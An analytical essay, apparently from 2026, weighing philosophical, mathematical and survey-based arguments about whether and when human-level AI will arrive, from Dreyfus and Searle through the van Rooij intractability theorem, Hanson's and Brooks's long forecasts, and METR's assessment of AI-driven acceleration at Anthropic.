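In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that long practice lets an experienced driver or chess player see at once what matters in a situation, without working through rules. He argued that nobody can write this ability down as rules, because each rule needs further rules about when to apply it, and the background knowledge that people take for granted is endless. Most AI researchers of the time were trying to write it down, and Dreyfus expected them to fail.

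Chalmers answered Dreyfus the same way he answered Penrose. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, but he allowed that it might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. The leading AI systems of 2026 are such networks. Their programs follow exact rules, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules of grammar or good driving. The systems' skill comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Dreyfus was therefore largely right about the methods of his day, but his argument gives little reason to doubt the methods that replaced them.

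He was only partly right even about the older methods. IBM's Deep Blue had nothing like a grandmaster's intuition for a position, but it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did so by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that people had largely written by hand.

Dreyfus also thought that skill depends on having a body and caring about what happens. The lapses of taste in Mollick's trials are roughly the kind of failure Dreyfus would have looked for. But Claude Fable 5.2 corrected them quickly once they were pointed out, so the lack of a body can hardly have caused them.

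Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, raised a related objection about computing time. When something changes, a thinker has to work out which beliefs to revise. Moving a cup changes where the coffee is but not what colour the cup is, and in principle any belief might bear on any other. This is the frame problem, and solving it in general is computationally intractable. However, Guerzhoy notes that Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly. A machine that made good guesses would be enough. Software agents that complete three-hour programming tasks already do some of this, because they have to keep track of what each change affects.

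### Understanding and performance

John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese. The replies look fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand what it produces either. Ned Block imagined a machine that would seem intelligent without thinking, because it would look up each reply in an immense table of prepared conversations.

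Both arguments concern what underlies a machine's behaviour, and neither limits what the machine can do. Searle could be right about understanding even if machines did all the accounting. Chalmers therefore set both arguments aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour.

The dispute has revived now that some philosophers think AGI has arrived. Commenters under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* objected that the case for its arrival depends on behaviourism and the Turing Test, and one hoped for an answer to Searle. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter in *Nature*, warns that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching instead of real cognition. The difference could matter in practice, because a system that only matches familiar patterns should fail at unfamiliar tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote games for Mollick's undocumented keyboard,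 which is a small piece of evidence that it can do more than match familiar patterns.

### Can anyone build what nobody can model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In a review of the same title, Saba (2022) called their argument perhaps the strongest anyone had made against strong AI.

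Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. In a complex system such as a brain or a climate, vast numbers of parts interact and the interactions themselves change, so equations that fit the past may no longer fit next year. The planets, by contrast, obey fixed laws and affect one another in simple ways, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith repeat the argument in *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, where they describe complex systems as fundamentally irregular and unpredictable.

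Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about brains, that is weak grounds for concluding that nobody can build a machine that does what brains do. People often build things without a model of how they work. Breeders produced faster horses long before anyone understood genes, and steam engines had pumped water out of mines for a century before Sadi Carnot analysed their efficiency. Evolution produced the brain without any model. Machine learning is somewhat like breeding, in that engineers choose a network and a way of training it, test the result and keep what works. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly call the trained network a model, since it is a mathematical object, but it is not a model of a brain.

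The argument also conflates predicting a system with producing behaviour like the system's. No weather model can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but a good one can generate a year of plausible Parisian weather. Likewise, an AI drafting a contract needs only wording that serves its purpose, not the exact words a particular lawyer would have chosen. The difficulty of modelling brains is a stronger objection to brain emulation, which does try to copy the system, though Chalmers required an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour.

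Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They do not prove that no other kind of theory could succeed. This matters a good deal for a forecast over centuries, since mathematicians will have time to develop new techniques.

Landgrebe and Smith's second argument, drawn mainly from earlier work, does not depend on copying the brain. They argue that the world is full of complex systems, which people cope with but a machine that has learned from the past will not. Simon (2023), reviewing the book for the journal *Dialectica*, questions whether people cope as well as this suggests. Individuals do not obviously cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and computer models, despite their faults, are arguably the best tools for dealing with hurricanes.

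The book's record so far is mixed. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) contrasted it with Elon Musk's 2020 statement that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and rejected his forecast with the words "not by 2025, not ever". Musk's deadline passed without such a machine. But the book also has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book was published, and using language is now among the things AI does best. The argument about coping is harder to assess. Running a business in a changing market would be a good test, but Mollick stopped his trial before the model reached that stage.

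### The intractability theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could in principle carry it out. They argue that finding the right program is hopelessly hard, so that any AI made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". This puts computing time at the centre of the question, where Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, had already argued that it belongs.

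The proof by van Rooij and colleagues concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K that behaves approximately as people do.

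The bar for "approximately" is extremely low. Suppose a person might display 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours in any given situation. A program that chooses at random will behave like a person 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a "non-negligible" margin, which means at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*, where *n* is the length of the description of the situation. If *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2, the margin is one in a million, so a program that behaves like a person 1.0001% of the time is good enough. Her method for finding such a program also needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

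The theorem is that no method can do this tractably, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues use a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of *n* binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but in 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved it intractable. The proof links the two problems in four steps:

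1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program of that length could have done so. If it does not, the answer is almost certainly that there is no perfect program.

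This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. So the fast method cannot exist.

The claim that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable rests on an unproved assumption. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of deciding whether three colours are enough for a map on which no two neighbouring territories may share a colour. Almost all computer scientists believe that at least some of these problems have no fast method. Because the proof uses random sampling, it needs the slightly stronger assumption that some of them have no fast method even if the method can use randomness and make occasional errors (NP ⊄ BPP). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove this assumption, but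 it removes the usual reason for expecting NP-hard problems to take exponentially long.

### Whose behaviour is the theorem about?

The main objection is to the proof rather than the assumption. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof switches from one distribution to another. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the objection in 2026. Dr. Ingenia is supposed to learn from a distribution of human behaviour, but the proof gives her method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. It therefore requires a method that works on practically any distribution, and a method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those samples. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that some patterns that look learnable are infeasible to learn,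 which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so the same steps would "prove" that no computer can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. The steps would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

The underlying error is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. Real human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in sentences. A learner can exploit this structure through its inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. For example, the first networks to do well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images.

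According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample from in a reasonable time. Human behaviour, if it is computation, presumably belongs among these. But the restriction excludes far too little, because it still admits imaginary populations who talk gibberish most of the time.

One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, for instance, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that no one could learn the pattern from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that a learner who also sees the intermediate steps may find the task much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner is certain to fail, but for an uninteresting reason. He argues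 that nobody has proved that human-level AI is unachievable or that human behaviour is intractable to learn, and that anyone who wants to will first need a mathematical definition of "human-like". He does not claim to have shown the opposite.

Children are a difficult case for the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation, so a child's brain is a computer that learns human-like behaviour from a few years of samples. They could reply that evolution supplied the right inductive biases and that engineers may never find them. This is a reasonable concern about what research can achieve, but a theorem about arbitrary distributions doesn't support it.

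In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy applies the point to evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human language, and producing them is intractable in the relevant sense, then either the standard assumption about NP is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. He prefers to doubt the assumption. The second option is less absurd than he suggests, given the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described, but it is a lot to assume in order to keep the impossibility claim.

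*intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism*, a November 2025 post from Against Professional Philosophy, restates the argument by applying similar mathematics to the work of scientists. It draws on theorems about inferring the function or algorithm behind a set of observations. If the explanation can be any length, this problem is uncomputable in general. With a length limit it is still NP-hard, even when the system under study runs quickly. The post uses these results against the view that the mind is a mechanism. But a mechanism can exist even if it is very hard to identify from its behaviour, and these results again concern the general problem. They are a better reason to expect slow progress in cognitive science than to reject mechanism.

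### What the theorem would lead one to expect

Van Rooij and colleagues predict from the theorem that AI will be "off by light-years" however much it improves, and that rigorous testing will quickly expose any apparent likeness to people as false. They say the same of whole capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, and they deny that engineers could get around the problem by building a mind piece by piece.

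Strict testing does expose weaknesses, as in Epoch AI's trial on its own office work. But the theorem's bar is only slightly above chance, and a program that picked characters at random would score nothing on such tasks. Mistakes that people would not make show that AI falls short of human-like behaviour, but they do not show that it cannot beat random choice. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in "trivially simple situations", but drafting a research article is not one of those, and the theorem does not specify how complex a situation must be before AI fails.

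Worst-case hardness has been a poor guide to practice elsewhere too. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI and other advances in computing already provide most of the benefits people would expect if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. These advances didn't require settling whether P equals NP, because the cases that matter in practice are often not the hardest ones.

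Even a repaired proof would also leave open whether human-level AI must be human-like. Dr. Ingenia has to reproduce what people do, including their habits and errors. An employer who wants a bridge design checked does not care whether the machine works as a person would. Deep Blue did not play like Kasparov, and a program that predicted his every move, including his blunders, would have been a weaker opponent than Deep Blue despite resembling him more.

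## The view that it is many decades or centuries away

Many people accept that human-level AI is possible but expect it to take most of this century, or several centuries. This view used to be more common. Cotra (2026) recalls in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that ten years ago, people often debated whether AGI was more than a century away or could arrive in as little as 20 years. Today even people who are fairly relaxed about the dangers of AI often expect it within five or ten years.

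The best-known long estimates came from people who had known the field for decades and had watched it move slowly.

### Hanson's estimate

Robin Hanson, the economist who found Chalmers's conclusion too weak, was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI and assessed what the field had achieved in about 20 years. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true to the video, and 8% both true and about something important in it. Hanson thought this was good for such a hard problem.

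In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that over those 20 years the field had come 5–10% of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference with 20 years' experience roughly agreed. He concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

The method has an obvious attraction, since researchers have seen the last 20 years of their own subfield and nobody has seen the next 20. Hanson went on asking experts he met at talks and workshops until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists their answers, including these:

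| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
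| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson extrapolated from such answers and estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most of them. In a later interview with AI Impacts, he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He also thought progress was unlikely to come in jumps large enough for human-level AI to arrive with little warning.

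Hanson's sample was small and informal. He asked about 15 people, mostly ones he happened to meet, and one of them studied human vision instead of AI. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that researchers who gave a date directly tended to say 30 or 40 years, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's respondents estimating 5–10% progress in the past 20. One possible explanation she gave was that his few respondents came from slow subfields or were hard to impress.

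Hanson asked about each subfield as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, to avoid favoring areas that happened to do well. This wording may introduce another bias, because the question will tend to miss the biggest advance if it comes in something that was not a subfield 20 years ago, such as a single program that writes both software and essays on request. "Distance" also has no unit, so two experts who agreed about every result in their field could still give different percentages.

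### What happens if the pace changes

If a subfield covers a fraction *p* of the distance to human level in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the whole distance takes 20/*p* years. An answer of 10% therefore implies 200 years and an answer of 5% implies 400, which gives Hanson's range of two to four centuries. Both totals include the 20 years already past.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this formula to Hanson's survey and got a median of 372 years from 2020, which is 2392. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives this figure, because 5% progress in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

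If AI covered 7% of the distance to human level from 1992 to 2012, near the middle of Hanson's range, the whole distance would take 286 years at a constant pace. If the pace instead doubled every 20 years, AI would cover 7%, then 14%, then 28%, for a total of 49% after 60 years. The next 20 years would add up to 56%, so AI would reach human level after about 78 years.

| Pace, given 7% in 1992–2012 | Distance covered by 2026 | Whole distance | Arrival |
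|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12% | 286 years | 2278 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 17% | 78 years | 2070 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 24% | 54 years | 2046 |

Three forecasters who each accepted a different row of this table would hardly disagree about how far AI has come, since nobody can measure progress well enough to distinguish 12% of the way from 24%. Yet their dates would differ by more than two centuries, entirely because of what they assume about the speed of progress. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in 2020 that human-level AI was half a century to a century away, or more. The early end of that range is 2070, so his estimate, unlike Hanson's, is compatible with considerable acceleration.

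Some of the answers to Hanson's own survey cast doubt on the assumption of a steady pace while he was still collecting them. Of the nine people whose view on acceleration he recorded, four thought their subfield was speeding up, and all four answered in 2014 or later. Kelley, Kautz and Legault said the change had come in the two to five years before they answered, so it began between about 2011 and 2013, when neural networks started to overtake older methods at recognising images.

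Some of the individual answers now look less accurate than others. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20% for language implies that AI will reach human level in 2093 and is about a third of the way there today. That is hard to believe given how well current systems translate, summarise and argue. Dollar's figure of under 1% for grasping implies a wait of about 2,000 years or more, which also looks far too long, but robot hands have improved much more slowly than language models. Hanson's method therefore did worst on the work that newer definitions of AGI cover, and somewhat better on the physical work they leave out.

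### Experience and pessimism

AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at a constant pace, the 107 usable answers implied a median of 36 years from 2020 to reach human level, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. Two thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating.

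Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, and answers did differ with experience. Those from researchers with less than ten years' experience implied a median wait of 24 years from 2020. The median was 86 years for those with at least ten years' experience and 142 for those with at least 20, though only eight people were in that last group.

AI Impacts suggested two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, in which case older researchers were averaging a few fast years with many slow ones, and their answers would give too late a date if the fast pace continued. Alternatively, newer researchers may have overestimated the progress they had seen.

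The pattern could also come from the arithmetic. Someone unsure of the answer may well pick a round number like 10%, however long they have worked in the field. An answer of 10% implies 50 years for the whole distance if it covers five years of progress, and 200 years if it covers 20. If many people answered this way, experienced researchers would look more pessimistic than newer ones even if the two groups agreed. The surveys cannot rule this out, so experienced researchers' longer estimates deserve less weight than their experience suggests.

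### Sciences that took a century or more

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. He has worked in AI since 1976 and is usually the most pessimistic person in any survey of experts. In 2018 Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, compared AI with other problems that took a very long time:

- Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Rainer Weiss had sketched the successful method in 1967, when lasers and computers were already in wide use.
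- Physicists had been promising controlled nuclear fusion in forty years' time for more than sixty years.
- Chemistry took millennia, although anyone who could turn lead into gold would have become rich.
- Nobody had settled whether P equals NP after 47 years, and that problem needs no engineering at all.

Brooks suspected that human-level AI was harder than detecting gravitational waves, controlling fusion or working out chemistry, and that it would take hundreds of years.

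The examples show that a well-defined goal, clever people and a large reward do not guarantee quick success, but Brooks picked them because they were slow. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. To estimate how long AI is likely to take, one would need a list of hard problems chosen without knowing how they turned out, and a reason to think that AI resembles the slow ones. Of the problems on Brooks's 2018 list, P versus NP is still open, but he now thinks practical fusion power is increasingly likely in the next ten to twenty years.

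Brooks offered a more specific argument in 2020. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compared AI research before deep learning to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aircraft transformed war, trade and travel, and he expected AI to have effects on that scale. But in this analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon. A century of better aircraft would never get anyone there, because the journey needs rockets, which work on different principles. Nobody can say how hard the rocket will be to build, because nobody knows how strong the gravity is.

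Brooks admitted that he started with the belief and then found an analogy to fit it. The analogy shows how the most useful AI ever built could still be the wrong kind of machine, but it is weaker support for the claim that human-level AI is centuries away. People landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, because other engineers were developing rockets while aircraft improved.

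### The first-step fallacy

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who gave Hanson an estimate of 5%, later questioned whether such percentages mean anything. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she described what Hubert Dreyfus had called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success at a narrow task is a first step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

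Her criticism applies to pessimists as much as to optimists. If climbing trees is no progress towards the Moon, a researcher who reports having covered 5% of the distance is mistaken, and so is anyone who divides 20 years by 5% to estimate that the whole distance will take 400 years. AI could then reach human level much later than Hanson's date or much earlier, depending on when someone finds the right approach.

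The fallacy was easiest to see when each AI system did one thing. A program that played Go at a superhuman level could not play draughts or write a letter, so its victories were poor evidence about general intelligence. By contrast, the model that Mollick tested in 2026 wrote games, researched a business and built a course website. It may still lack something essential, but it is much harder to describe as narrow. Calling the inference a fallacy means only that narrow success does not prove general success will follow. Some first steps do lead to the goal, as the Wright brothers' gliders led to their aeroplane.

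### Where Brooks stands now

In his annual review of his predictions, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) gave himself mixed marks on language models. He had predicted in 2018 that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published the key paper. Both predictions were right, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. He expects robots' dexterity to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also expects researchers to try many replacements for today's artificial neurons, whose basic design dates from 1960, without finding a clear winner by 2036.

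In July, Brooks left his longer-range dates unchanged in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He still expects that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that none before 2050 will understand the existence of humans as a six-year-old does. These are the earliest dates he considers possible, so his best guesses must be later. The forecasts are about robots, and partly about what a robot understands, so they could still be correct even if AI did every office job.

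Brooks now sounds less certain about current methods, though. In 2020 he was sure that a hundred years of improving them would not be enough. In November, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) credited neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with "tremendous success after success". He warned that they might stop producing advances, but said nobody knows when that will happen or how much they can achieve before then.

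This time Brooks compared neural networks to steam power itself. Engineers first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a much more efficient engine made it useful in factories, and by about 1838 steamships could cross an ocean at a profit. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and still generates most electricity. Steam stopped driving new inventions only around 1900, because it was the wrong technology for cars and aircraft. Brooks concludes that every winning technology eventually runs into a problem it can't solve. That is a good reason to fund alternatives now, but steam succeeded for almost two hundred years before it reached its limit, and the example doesn't show whether neural networks will reach theirs before or after human level.

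### Ability and adoption

Some people who expect slow change mean change in the economy, not in what AI can do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet. They call such technologies "normal" even though they transformed the world, and contrast this view with the idea of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They distinguish between advancing AI methods, building useful products and adopting them, and they expect adoption to take decades. Companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology, and laws and habits change slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around the motors.

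Brooks made a similar case in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in August 2026. He estimated that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though copies cost nothing to make, and hardware takes longer. Past technologies needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

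None of this delays human-level AI, because HLMI depends on what machines could do, whether or not anyone employs them. A machine could meet the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI in 2030 even if most offices still ran on human labour in 2050. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI now hold roughly this view, expecting AGI very soon but the transformation of the physical world much later.

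In practice, it is harder to separate slow deployment from slow progress in ability. Brooks's main example of slow deployment is the self-driving car. He heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and almost 40 years later the leading American company, Waymo, had a licence to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Customers and regulators were hesitant, but the delay was also partly because the technology was unfinished for most of those years. The 1987 car could not have coped with a city, and Waymo's cars still need advice from remote staff when, for example, a power cut puts out the traffic lights. Developers discover many of the abilities a system lacks only by putting it to work, so slow adoption can also delay the last part of human-level ability.

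Adoption could also be faster. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view, common among people who work on AI safety, that superintelligence would change the world very soon after arriving, unlike electricity or the internet. This is plausible partly because a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting a company's software and training its staff. When a reader suggested that technology cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology he had mentioned.

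Customers are clearly not waiting 20 years to start buying AI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%. Growth that fast cannot last long, and buying AI is much easier than reorganising a business around it.

### Shorter estimates since 2025

Several people who were sceptical of rapid progress have changed their minds. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later called them "alien tools" that were rocking his profession. He had objected that the agents worked poorly, so better agents were enough to change his mind. Better agents would do less to persuade someone who, like Brooks, expects present methods to stop short of human level however useful they become.

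The researcher Ege Erdil, one of the better-known defenders of longer timelines, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025 in an episode titled *AGI Is Still 30 Years Away*. He returned in November 2026 to debate Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median year for full automation was by then 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would start improving itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put this above 50%, and the two agreed that the difference was not huge. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be quick progress for robotics, where Hanson's respondents had estimated that the field covered 5% or less of the distance to human level in 20 years.

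A few sceptics think AGI is much less likely to arrive soon. One recent argument puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Spread evenly over seven years, a chance of one in a thousand is about 0.014% a year. At that rate it would take almost 5,000 years to reach an even chance. Someone who holds this view and still expects AGI within a few centuries must think the yearly chance will rise steeply after 2032, and must explain why the rise cannot begin sooner.

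Part of the evidence for this extreme confidence is out of date. It included AI's poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test. Forecasters who cite the low score as evidence should also take the high one into account, although a high score on puzzles is not human-level AI.

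The same sceptics argue that general intelligence requires learning quickly from few examples, which current AI does badly, and that making the models bigger won't help. This objection has held up better, since language models still train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This may not matter for most office work, because a company can train a model once, at great expense, and then run as many copies as it likes. It matters more for tasks such as controlling robot hands, where examples are scarce and costly to collect.

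## The view that it is a few years away

Hanson's method divides the distance to human level by the pace of research, and assumes that people will keep doing the research. Most people who expect human-level AI within a few years reject that assumption. They think AI is taking over the work of improving AI, so progress will speed up well before machines can do most other jobs.

### How AI could speed up its own development

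AI research is an early candidate for automation. Nearly all of it happens on a computer, many of its results are easy to score, and the companies that build the models can test them with their own staff. A better model helps the staff write code, find bugs and run experiments, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. People in the field call this loop recursive self-improvement, especially once AI does most of the work without human direction.

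If AI helps build better AI, progress will keep accelerating only if AI adds research effort faster than the research gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Some steps also stay slow however clever the AI is, because tests of new training methods have to run on real chips.

If it does, AI should first outdo people at AI research, which is the SAR milestone, and then do the research that leads to TED-AI.

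### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators to the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied figures on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

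The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

One year is a short period for judging a trend, and the result depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise constant pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's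 earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is less well supported than its estimate of the speed. METR ran no controlled experiment. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. A new method can speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR may have had good grounds for attributing the acceleration to automation this time, but Anthropic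 redacted its reasoning.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic could have reasons to understate the speed-up as well as to exaggerate it. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low,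 but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

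If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three.
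2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the pace rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the pace therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping to the new pace takes more and more help. After several months of acceleration, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps ten.

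A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less.

Cotra notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelve. Such reports are weak support. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it thought the company's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

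An experiment by METR found a far smaller effect, with AI making software developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought the true figure was higher, because developers who expected AI to help them most were less willing to take part. The models have also improved a lot since the experiment.

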